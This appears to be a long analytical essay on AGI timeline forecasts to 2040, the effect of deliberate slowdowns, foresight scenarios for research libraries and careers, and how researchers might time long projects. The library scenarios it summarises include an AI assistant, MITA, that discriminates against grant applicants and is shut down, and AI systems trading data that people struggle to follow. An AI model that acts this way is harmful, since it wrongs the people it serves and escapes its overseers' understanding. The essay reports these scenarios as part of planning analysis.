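|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | 90% (estimated) |
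| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI: scientific progress doubles in speed | 55% (estimated) |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 50% (estimated) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 40% (estimated) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 27% (estimated) |
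| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 22% (estimated) |

The 90% figure involves the most guesswork. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three dates per forecaster for the arrival of the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than TED-AI. Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Smooth curves through each forecaster's dates give chances of roughly 97%, 85% and 75% that it arrives by the end of 2040, an average of 86%. TED-AI should come later than the Automated Coder, which lowers the figure. But in November all three forecasters moved their estimates much earlier and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which raises the figure by more. Anything from 85% to 95% would be defensible.

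The LEAP experts' conditional chance rises from 25% by 2039 to 50% by 2050. At a steady 2.3 points a year, it reaches 27.3% by 2040, or 22% after multiplying by 80%. The superforecasters' median is three years earlier than the experts'. If the rest of their curve is too, their conditional chance by 2040 is 34%, or 27% after multiplying by 80%.

The other estimates are interpolated between published forecasts. Samotsvety gave 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The researchers' combined answers in 2023 were 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that even the survey figures depend on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts had to fit a curve to each response and decide how to combine the curves. Ord's 55% adds a few percentage points to the 50% at the 2038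 median to account for the years just after it.

Two other numbers do not belong in the table. Metaculus's median of 2033 implies a chance of AGI by 2040 well above 50%, but its test for AGI is easier than most. In Epoch AI's survey, 90% of respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2040, but that figure is a share of respondents, not a probability.

The next table combines the seven forecasts in three ways. Each average is the sum of the probabilities, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the total weight.

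| Forecast | Equal weights | More weight on new evidence | More weight on recent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 90% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ord, 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erdil, 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Samotsvety, 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI researchers, 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 27% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LEAP experts, 22% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Sum of weighted probabilities | 334 | 524 | 654 |
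| **Average** | **48%** | **58%** | **65%** |

Equal weighting gives a forecast from before GPT-4 the same weight as one from last month, and it counts the LEAP survey twice. Merging the survey's two groups into one entry would raise the average to 52%. The second set of weights drops the 2023 forecasts and triples the weight of the two made after METR's report, one of which predicts an early date for AGI and the other a late one. The third set gives still more weight to Lifland and colleagues because the *AI 2027* scenario has been closer to events than most forecasts. The survey of 421 people suggests that this is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so 65% is near the top of what the record supports.

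The second average is the most reasonable of the three, and it gives a probability of just under 60% for AGI by 2040. Changing the guess of 90% to 85% or 95% would move that result by less than two points. The weights matter far more, since a planner who trusted only the LEAP experts would estimate 22%.

Averaging across definitions is crude, since the resulting 58% isn't the probability of any single event. The definitions probably make that figure too low for AGI in the ordinary sense. A TED-AI would outperform top experts, which is more than AGI requires, and full automation and agreement by a panel would normally come after AGI exists. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues leave out one of the main things that could delay AGI.

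### How a deliberate slowdown would change the result

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the pause, and the company can use what it learns when it trains the next model.

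Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar result for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait causing a 37-day delay. It uses the same forecasting model as Lifland, so the agreement is unsurprising. In both analyses, the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

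Limits on computing power would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their chips and shift most of them from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

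None of these measures would change the chance of AGI by 2040 much. The early forecasters give a low probability to AGI first arriving in any single year around then, so a one-year delay would lower their 90% by perhaps one percentage point, and the average by less. The effect on the next few years is much larger. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowdowns of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Adding the panel's forecasts to those of Lifland and colleagues makes their median dates seven to nine months later. In Oscar's example, someone who put the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 at about 20% might raise it to about 40%.

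Substantially changing the probability of AGI by 2040 would take an agreement that lasts for many years. The AI Futures Project describes such an agreement in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario as a proposal for an international effort to control when AI above a given level of capability appears, though its title could easily be mistaken for a forecast. In the scenario, countries coordinate before the United States passes serious regulation. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not safely slow down alone.

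Suppose such an agreement would cut the early forecasters' chance of TED-AI by 2040 from 90% to 20%, with some chance remaining because the agreement might come too late or be broken. If the agreement has a 5% chance of happening, their figure becomes 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20%, or 86.5%, and the second average falls from 58% to 57%. If it has a 50% chance, their figure becomes 55% and the average 47%. Only their figure changes in this calculation, because the other forecasts don't explicitly rule out a slowdown and may already allow for one.

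The Swift panel's answers suggest that 5% is closer to the truth than 50%. The panel put the overall chance of a one-year delay at 19%, and its members put the chance that such a delay would stretch to two years at 17% to 80%. Together, these figures imply a roughly 3% to 15% chance of a delay of two years or more, and a slowdown lasting into the 2040s must be even less likely. The forecasters thought a long slowdown would need government action, and perhaps a catastrophe to prompt it. Those with the earliest AGI dates tended to think government action less likely, since governments would have less time to act.

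## What reports on the future of research assume about AGI

A library director or dean who plans for the 2030s is more likely to have read a foresight report than a forecast of AGI. Foresight reports describe several possible futures to help an institution prepare, usually without estimating how likely each one is. Several recent ones cover research publishing and careers, but none contains a numerical probability for AGI. In most of the futures they describe, people still write and judge papers.

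### What each report covers

*The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (2024) is a set of four futures written for North American research libraries by the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI). More than 300 of the two organizations' members helped shape it. The introduction describes the futures as ranging from the failure of AI to AGI, which it calls an "as-yet conceptual notion", but none of the four includes AGI. Even in the scenario called Autonomous AI, where lawmakers in 2035 are discussing rights for AI, the technology has not reached AGI.

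An update, *Strategic Implications of AI Futures for Research Libraries* (Estlund and Hudson Vitale, 2026), followed in March 2026. It kept the year 2035 and the same four futures but renamed some of them. It also added detailed advice, with deadlines from one month to two years.

The European Commission is funding a study of research careers. *Researchers' Careers in 2040* (Gheorghiu, Andreescu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's scenarios, which are a picture of world science in 2040 and a preferred alternative called Living Knowledge. The summary gives no date or probability for AGI. The Global Young Academy's *Workshop* notice invited policymakers to comment on the study's policy advice at an online meeting on 7 October, before the final report, so the advice was still open to change then.

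In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) imagine a bright 2036 and a dark one, and say that neither is meant as a prediction. Both authors work in computing education and draw on their experience as reviewers, editors and conference chairs.

*The Legacy of Early 21st-Century Academia* (Maynard, 2025) looks back from the year 2100 and describes several histories that differ on whether and when AGI arrives. Maynard, who directs an initiative at Arizona State University, edited a first draft produced by ChatGPT. On one of the document's three paths, AGI rapidly improves itself past human level around the 2040s. On another, AI levels off and never becomes AGI, and on the third, it stays a partner to human scholars. An annex adds a different history, in which AI collapses in 2035 and the first AGI academics join universities by 2100.

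The boldest statement about AGI comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. In an email quoted in the *Nature* feature *Science in 2050* (Adam, 2026), he sees "a good likelihood" that superintelligent AI will do all scientific research by 2050. He adds that people might still do science as a hobby, but without contributing anything useful. He also expects AGI by 2050. "A good likelihood" could mean 55% or 90%, so his statement is hard to compare with other forecasts.

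| Report | Written | Year described | AGI | Who writes and judges research | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Research Libraries | May 2024 | 2035 | Not reached in any of four futures | People in three futures; AI and people in the fourth | Prepare for all four |
| Estlund and Hudson Vitale | March 2026 | 2035 | No date or probability | The same | Train staff, prepare collections, set rules for AI |
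| Gheorghiu and colleagues | June 2026 | 2040 | No date or probability | People, with AI's help | Build public AI and reward the checking of results |
| Dougherty and Kiesler | August 2026 | 2036 | No date or probability | People with AI's help, or AI that nobody can check | Record how AI was used and credit reviewers |
| Maynard | April 2025 | 2100 | Around the 2040s, by 2100 or never | People on two paths, mostly AI on the third | Reform academic incentives |
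| Adam | January 2026 | 2050 | By 2050, according to Bostrom | AI, according to Bostrom; people in the rest of the feature | None |

### Journals and careers in the 2030s

The library scenarios follow an invented character, Alex Rutherford, who directs a grant-making foundation and has an AI assistant called MITA. In Democratizing AI, society designs AI carefully and trusts it, and librarians are influential members of research teams. In Technocratic AI, large technology companies build publishing systems with publishers, and research is limited to institutions that can pay for access. Journals change least in Divisive AI, where the existing system resists reform and becomes more exclusive. In that scenario, Alex has to shut MITA down because it discriminates against grant applicants in the emails it drafts.

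In Autonomous AI, the foundation promotes MITA to codirector. A system based on AI and automatic proof checking has replaced peer review. Part of the literature is data that AI systems share with one another and that people struggle to follow. There are fewer doctoral students and postdocs than a decade earlier, because their pay has risen while research budgets have stayed flat. Some fields have "armies" of AI researchers, while others have hardly changed. AI research platforms do much of what reference librarians used to do.

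Gheorghiu and colleagues describe a future in which people stay in charge for longer. By 2040 AI does much of the work of recombining existing knowledge, while researchers frame the problems, interpret and validate the results, and make judgements where the evidence is uncertain. Researchers fall into three tiers according to their access to computing power and laboratories. A small elite sets the agenda, and at the bottom is a growing group with insecure jobs that AI could increasingly do. AI also produces claims faster than anyone can test them against the physical world, and AI ranking systems determine which work gets noticed.

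In Living Knowledge, the preferred alternative, people accept these trends and try to direct them. Europe runs its own advanced AI, the Glass Engine, which outsiders can audit and challenge. People trust a claim if others can trace and check it, whichever journal it appears in. Funders support groups of people and AI systems instead of individual grant-holders, and the groups create new jobs, such as "dissent curator". Engineers, clinicians and others without a doctorate can join a project if they have relevant skills.

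In Dougherty and Kiesler's bright scenario for 2036, a researcher with a discovery about teaching programming no longer waits 9 to 12 months for publication. AI checks the analysis, reproduces the results and finds related work, while human reviewers focus on whether the finding is important and plausible. In the dark scenario, AI produces more papers and reviews than anyone can verify, and researchers read only AI summaries of them.

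In one version, people stay in control and the results are good, while in the other, AI takes over the writing and reviewing and nobody can trust it. Neither version includes AI that does research and reviewing so well that human checks add little, which is the case that matters most for a plan that has to work after AGI. Dougherty and Kiesler write that "AI will not replace reviewers" because they see judgement as "a deeply human and social process". That is a prediction, although they say their two visions are not. It could still come true after AGI if journals want a person to answer for each decision, but the reason would no longer be that AI can't do the job.

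Autonomous AI comes closer to the missing case but still underestimates what AI would be able to do. It describes a workforce in 2035 in which AI does well on routine problems with precedents, while work on its reasoning and creativity is at an early stage. Yet Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026, nine years before the scenario's end date. Maynard's annex is outdated in the same way, since it describes mathematicians around 2050 using AI to check proofs and suggest intermediate steps.

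The library scenarios underestimate AI partly because its capability is not one of the two uncertainties that define them. The four futures combine high and low levels of how deliberately society designs AI and how well society adapts, so AI capability varies only as a side effect. When Estlund and Hudson Vitale updated the scenarios, they concluded that the original two uncertainties still separated the possible futures best.

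Adam mentions Bostrom's prediction about AI in the first paragraph and then moves on. Most of the feature concerns what human scientists may achieve by 2050 in fusion, medicine and cosmology. One astronomer expects researchers to argue about any claimed sign of alien life for decades, perhaps until the end of the century. The European Space Agency has been collecting ideas for missions around 2050, including a robot landing on Mercury, because missions can take a couple of decades to plan and build. If Bostrom is right, AI would settle or take over most of this work. Sandwalk's blog post *These AI predictions are becoming ridiculous!* (2026) criticizes Adam for neither questioning the prediction nor considering its implications. The criticism about implications is fair whether or not Bostrom's date is right.

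### Which advice would survive AGI in 2030

If AGI arrived in 2030, universities would still have staff and students in 2031. Journals could insist on human reviewers for years, just as funders now keep AI out of grant review for reasons unrelated to its ability. But a report's advice would fail if it depended on people remaining better than AI at a cognitive task, or if it took too long to produce benefits.

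Several of the libraries' larger projects have one or both of these problems. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 update wanted at least 20% of new recruits to be specialists in AI, including data science and machine learning. A specialist hired in 2027 would have about three years before AI could do most of the job. The update also recommends a service in which librarians assess AI tools for particular research uses. This is feasible while librarians can recognise a bad answer, but it becomes much harder once the answers go beyond what they know. The workshop also proposed a national AI research assistant, which could be obsolete before it opened.

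The careers that Gheorghiu and colleagues describe are more likely to become obsolete, because they depend on people framing and validating research ten years after AGI would have arrived. Some of the new jobs might survive because the public wants human oversight, but nobody could justify them on the grounds that people do the work better. The Glass Engine would also be late. Europe would have to agree on it, pay for it and build it by 2030 to have its own system when AGI arrives.

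Dougherty and Kiesler want universities to count reviewing towards tenure. Someone hired under such a rule in 2028 would typically come up for tenure around 2034, when human reviewing might be mostly a formality. Some of their proposed benchmarks for AI reviewers would still work. A program can check whether a reference exists however capable the AI is, but measuring how often AI misjudges earlier research requires someone who knows the right answer. Maynard's main lesson is that universities should reward cooperation and careful work over publication counts. This is good advice, but it would take decades to change how AI develops.

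Other recommendations would keep their value or gain some:

- **Short staff training.** Lessons that take a few months pay for themselves well before 2030.
- **Rights and consent.** The libraries' update recommends reviewing old digitisation contracts and deciding which culturally sensitive collections AI developers may not use. AI's ability doesn't change who has the right to give permission.
- **Records of what AI did.** Dougherty and Kiesler propose that journals' submission systems store this in a form that machines can read. The more of a paper AI produces, the more a later reader will need it.
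- **Limits on AI agents.** Estlund and Hudson Vitale want rules for what an agent may read or change in a library's systems without human approval.
- **Shared laboratories and computing.** Gheorghiu and colleagues would run automated laboratories as public utilities and allocate time by scientific priority. If AI supplies plenty of ideas, access to equipment will largely decide who can test them.

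Apart from the laboratories, most of these are cheap or quick, and even a planner who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2030 would have reason to do them.

### The case for leaving out probabilities

Estlund and Hudson Vitale compare scenarios to a wind tunnel because a library can use them to test its plans in four different futures without knowing how likely each one is. The library can then sort the results into actions that help in all four, bets that succeed only in some, minimum safeguards, and signs to watch for. They argue that a single "most likely" forecast can mislead planners when change is abrupt and several forces interact.

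Other institutions use scenarios for similar reasons. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, worked with more than 100 experts on four scenarios for the EU's place in the world in 2040, and recommends using them to stress-test policies. Mesko (2026) points out in *Science Needs A Better Way To Think About The Future* that the world may change a great deal between the start of a research programme and its results, and wants scientists to explore possible futures routinely.

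The poor state of AGI forecasting strengthens this defence. After reviewing the forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues also advised planners to treat AGI dates as scenarios. People who would never agree on a probability can often agree on what to do, which matters when library directors plan together. Two foresight specialists whom Adam interviewed described limits on how far ahead they can look. Richard Watson thinks their methods work best 10 to 15 years ahead. Alex Ayad could describe AI in 2027 or 2028 but wasn't confident about 2030.

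### What planners lose without them

Scenarios test a plan only against the futures they include, so an institution that leaves AGI out of every scenario plans as though its probability were zero. That was already hard to defend in May 2024, when the latest large survey of AI researchers implied a chance of about 26% by 2035. For the European scenarios, even the lowest of the main forecasts implies a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. Official bodies can include drastic outcomes, as Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, does in a 2040 scenario in which most jobs disappear.

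Planning with scenarios that have no probabilities also tends to favour measures that are moderately useful in all of them. At the libraries' workshop in December 2024, each group proposed strategies for one future. The facilitator merged them, the groups voted, and the strategies that did well across several futures became the recommended list. The Autonomous AI group suggested "kill switch" procedures and isolating critical systems from the network, but these didn't make the list, presumably because they seemed less urgent in the other three futures. Fifteen months later, Estlund and Hudson Vitale added rules for containing AI agents as a new strategy, because agents were arriving in library systems.

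Reports that set probabilities aside tend to reintroduce them. The update advises planners to prefer plausibility to probability, but it also calls the two less carefully designed futures, Laissez-Faire AI (formerly Divisive AI) and Autonomous AI, the "more likely" reference points for the near term. It gives no estimate of how much more likely they are, so a director can't tell whether to move a tenth of the budget or half of it.

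The missing probability can change a decision. Suppose a library can fund a service for human researchers that is worth 10 if AGI has not arrived by 2040 and 2 if it has. For the same money, it can digitise a collection worth 6 either way. The service is the better choice only if the chance of AGI by 2040 is below 50%. At the 22% that the LEAP experts' answers imply, the service is worth 8.2 on average. At 58%, a weighted average of the main forecasts, it is worth 5.4. A vote across scenarios would probably choose the collection both times, because it does reasonably well in every future. If the LEAP experts are right, that choice loses more than a quarter of the average value the service would have provided.

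Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes more easily than scenario writers. Panels that made numerical forecasts of AI's progress in 2025 and 2026 found out within months that they had mostly underestimated it. Nobody can mark a scenario wrong if it was never presented as a prediction, so a set of scenarios can stay in use long after events have overtaken parts of it.

Institutions can still use scenarios. The Association of Research Libraries (2025) has published a toolkit for repeating its exercise, and a library could use it to add a fifth future, with AGI in 2030, and give each of the five a rough range of probabilities. If participants can't agree on the ranges, they can still work out how likely AGI would have to be before they would change the library's spending.

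## What researchers should start, delay or hand over

Someone who begins a book or a doctorate commits several years at once, whereas a library can revise its spending every year. That person needs to compare how long the project will take with how long AGI might take to arrive. If the work is useful only when finished before AGI, its expected value is roughly the value it would have if finished in time, multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives after it is finished.

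### What a slow project is still worth

Toby Ord did this calculation for books in his essay for Forethought. A book needs about five years, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He had hesitated to start *The Precipice*, his book on the largest risks to humanity, because AGI might come too soon. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

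The answer is very different for anyone who accepts the earliest forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their nearest equivalent to AGI, will arrive before 2028. A paper that takes until the end of 2027 to have its effect has by then lost about half its expected value, and a book started now has four more years to go. The table shows how much of its expected value a project keeps, assuming it becomes worthless when AGI arrives.

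| Forecast | Ready by the end of 2027 | Ready by the end of 2031 | Ready by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 95% | 80% | 45% |
| Erdil | 90% | 73% | 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Most of these figures are estimates. Erdil's row is based on the 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that Patel reports, with the rest of the probability spread evenly up to the 2040 median. The last row is based on the middle of the 35–65% range, with three-quarters of the probability between 2028 and 2040 assumed to fall in the first four years. Using the ends of the range instead would leave the book with 24% or 16% of its value. A deliberate slowdown would leave it with more.

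Even 20% doesn't settle whether to write the book, because whatever the author does instead loses value too. Suppose the alternative is a paper that has its effect within a year. On Ord's and Erdil's forecasts, the book is the better choice if, before allowing for AI, it would have been worth at least about 1.2 times as much as the paper. On the earliest forecast, it would need to have been worth 2.5 times as much. Many books would meet the lower threshold and a good number would meet the higher one, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

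Ord's list of slow projects includes founding a field or an organisation, foundational research, a doctorate, a major career change and training students. He thinks people working on transformative AI do too little of this. His own example is Giving What We Can, which he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. The five-year calculation overstates the value of such projects, because their benefits build up over decades. On Ord's forecast, a project that takes five years to get going and then produces benefits evenly for ten more keeps only about 60% of its value, because AGI may interrupt it at any point.

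The sum undervalues work that stays useful after AGI. If half of a book's value would survive, the book keeps 90% of its value on Ord's forecast and 60% on the earliest one, instead of 80% and 20%. The two results then differ by a factor of 1.5 rather than four. Researchers can often influence how much of their work stays useful after AGI, though not when AGI arrives. The sum also leaves out leverage, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines as a strategy's expected impact if AGI arrives at a given date.

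Planning around one forecaster's latest median is risky. Around the end of 2024, Nikola Jurkovic expected AGI in 2027 and argued in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that only things that must happen before AGI matter, because "AGI can do the rest". In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029 but stood by the advice. Nine months later, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and urged people in AI safety to choose work that pays off within six to 12 months. A doctoral student who replanned after each post would have changed course three times in two years.

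Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students in AI at MIT, thinks a doctorate copes with change better than its length suggests. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that a student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and that if the frontier moves, the student can move with it. This is true of some doctorates, but a student two years into building an instrument, or with a grant tied to one question, has much less freedom to change direction.

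### Whether to wait for better tools

Some AI safety researchers have argued since early 2025 that engineering-heavy projects should wait, because AI will soon do most of the engineering. This resembles an old puzzle about space travel, in which a probe launched in 2040 overtakes one launched in 2025 because it has a better engine. A simple calculation shows when waiting would get research done sooner.

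Suppose a project would take 24 months with today's tools, new tools double a researcher's output every year, and the researcher must keep the tools chosen at the start. After a wait of *w* months, the work takes 24 × 2<sup>−*w*/12</sup> months. The first month of waiting saves about 1.35 months of work, so the project finishes earlier. Each further month saves less, and after about 5.7 months, waiting longer delays the finish.

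The picture changes if the researcher can upgrade along the way, because the work then speeds up while it is under way.

| Start | Labour with fixed tools | Finish with fixed tools | Labour with upgrades | Finish with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | Month 24 | 15 months | Month 15 |
| After 5.7 months | 17 months | Month 23 | 12 months | Month 18 |
| After 12 months | 12 months | Month 24 | 9 months | Month 21 |
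| After 24 months | 6 months | Month 30 | 5 months | Month 29 |

So even a perfectly timed delay brings the result forward by only one month, and only if the tools are fixed. For a project of less than about 17 months, waiting never brings the finish forward. Waiting does save labour. With fixed tools, a researcher who has something else worth doing can wait a year, put in half the work and still finish in month 24.

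Most researchers can upgrade their tools during a project, since switching to a new model usually takes an afternoon. If they want the result soon, they should start now, because waiting only delays it. This holds even if progress is faster. If tools doubled output every six months, a researcher who had to keep the same tools throughout would do best to wait nearly nine months and would finish in month 17 or 18, but one who started at once and kept upgrading would finish in under 12 months. Waiting makes more sense where the tools are fixed, as in a trial with an approved protocol or software that a regulator must recertify after each change.

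The calculation assumes that AI speeds up the whole project, which is seldom true. Suppose only half of the 24 months is engineering, and the rest is interviews, fieldwork or thinking that AI doesn't speed up. A researcher who does the engineering first and upgrades along the way finishes in month 21, while one who leaves the engineering until last finishes in month 17, without having waited. The most useful advice is therefore probably to start the project but put off the parts that better AI will speed up.

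The human effort needed is falling fastest for long tasks that, like the short research tasks AI agents already complete unaided, are well specified and easy to check. Formal proof checking is an example. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a four-person team verified the proof of the Poincaré conjecture for the first time by using AI to write millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anyone who had begun that by hand in 2022 would have spent years on work that AI now does much faster. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that mathematicians use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature. That is a sensible project to hand over and, unless someone needs a particular result now, a reasonable one to delay for a year.

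The calculation omits several things that matter to researchers. Early results often show that the question was wrong, and someone who waits finds this out later. A rival may publish first. People also learn by doing the work, so a student who spends a year waiting for better tools has a year less experience when the tools arrive. Nobody has shown that AI doubles the output of a whole research project every year. In METR's early trial, programmers misjudged whether AI was making them faster or slower, so a researcher's own impression of how quickly AI is increasing their output is a poor basis for a schedule.

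Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist who helped to invent diffusion models, made a stronger version of the argument in a talk at Stanford in June 2026. He warned young researchers that a single prompt to a new model may soon outdo two years of their work, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk. He said the computing power used to train the largest models had grown about ten-million-fold in ten years, and advised choosing problems that get easier as it grows. He also told them not to let AI write their first drafts, because he thinks that means handing over the thinking too.

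Isola responds to the same worry by pointing out that next year's AI may depend on this year's research. That is true of a few machine learning projects, but of very few in fields such as medieval history. His other answer applies more widely. Asked whether to keep working on cancer diagnosis when AI may cure cancer in *N* years, he says that many lives are at stake in *N* years, and that *N* could turn out to be ten times larger. By the same reasoning, research can be worth doing if it helps people before AGI, even if AGI then makes it obsolete.

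### Leaving an agenda for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a theory that needs 15 years of work can still be a good choice even if AGI may arrive in three. The argument concerns alignment research but would apply to any field where AI takes over the work. People will be able to give the first AIs that do research only the directions that somebody has already set out clearly, and each new piece of research changes which directions are available. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can therefore serve as a prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.

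Ord defends slow projects on the grounds that there is a four-in-five chance of finishing them before AGI arrives. Nesov's defence would hold even if AGI were certain to arrive first, because it relies on a different quantity in the lead-time sum, the share of a project's value that survives if AGI comes before the project is finished.

David Manheim agreed in a reply to Nesov's post, giving the further reason that roughly human-level AI could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, and that making the first safe would not necessarily make the second safe. He thinks people treat the scenario they find most likely as certain, and so neglect research that would be very valuable in the others.

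Critics of the post accept that an unfinished agenda is better than nothing, but object that deep theory takes time away from testing or monitoring existing systems, and that time is scarce if only a few years remain. An AI able to finish a 15-year programme may also need little help to begin one. Both points are reasons to write the agenda down early and in outline. The first month of work, which states the problem and explains why the obvious approaches fail, is likely to help a later AI much more than the thirtieth.

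A more serious objection is that AI labour follows its owner's priorities. An agenda is useful only if somebody devotes computing power to it, and the companies with the most computing power have their own plans. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gives outside researchers the blunt rule of multiplying a research direction's importance by the probability that people inside an AI company will use it. If an unfinished agenda could provide 30% of the finished work's value, but there is only a one-in-three chance that anyone uses it, its expected value is about 10% of the finished work's.

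Mathematics is an early example of the problem. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration that complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their discipline (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). DeepTech reports that more than 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days, and that it warned companies against treating unsolved problems merely as tests for their models. A company that wants to impress investors will pick a famous problem over an obscure one that would open up a whole area, and it has no particular reason to read an outsider's agenda.

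Outsiders don't need the companies' agreement if they can use the models themselves, and at the moment many can. DeepTech reports that Anthropic is giving researchers free credits through the Simons Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, and that OpenAI has announced free access for up to 200,000 scientists. But this access is to public models, and the physicist Tilloy (2026), in *The short age of dragon riders*, puts the leading companies' internal models a whole generation ahead. If AI research accelerates, that gap would represent more progress, and companies would have a stronger reason to keep their chips for themselves.

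How much of an unfinished research agenda survives therefore depends a lot on the field. A historian whose questions need a few hours of model time can expect to use public models, but a programme that needs thousands of chips will have to persuade their owner to share them. In both cases, someone else must be able to understand the agenda. This gives researchers a reason to publish unfinished ideas, which many have begun to hide.

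### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey on 29 October 2026 that shows how rapid automation affects the graduate students and postdocs who are supposed to carry a field forward. DeepTech says they had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous responses. Nearly all the responses came before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and all came before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

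The main question was whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* gives the share who said it had fallen as 69.9%, and Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the share who said it had risen as 9%. The other answers point the same way:

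- 76.3% expected it to become harder to get a post that can lead to tenure, and 6.9% expected it to become easier.
- 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.
- 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.
- About 55% disliked using AI in their research, and 31% liked it.

Many respondents use AI anyway. Of those who described their use, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove particular results. According to DeepTech, more than 60% of those who use it for research pay for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive subscription, mostly for fear of falling behind. One respondent compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor.

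Romero calls the results the sign of a dying field, but they don't support a claim that strong. Taking part was voluntary, so people upset about AI were probably more likely to answer. The main question asked which way people's likelihood of staying had changed but not by how much, so a drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 20%. The 8% who had decided to change course are a better guide to what will happen, though not all of them had left. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes summer interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming students to prominent professors, and reports that many were optimistic.

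Young scientists can also become discouraged for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine after the US government changed its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. The mathematicians weren't asked for a cause, but nearly 70% of them worried that money for basic mathematics was moving to private AI companies, so funding may explain some of the fall among them.

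Senior mathematicians have suggested that their younger colleagues could turn to "proof digestion", working out what an AI's proof shows and explaining it to others. More than half of the respondents would rather leave the field if that were the only work left. Some doubted that anyone would pay for it in the long term, and expected AI to learn to do it too. Yet when asked why they had chosen mathematics, they ranked solving problems only third, behind understanding a field deeply and creating or enjoying beauty. This work might appeal to more of them if it came with a permanent job and some room to explore.

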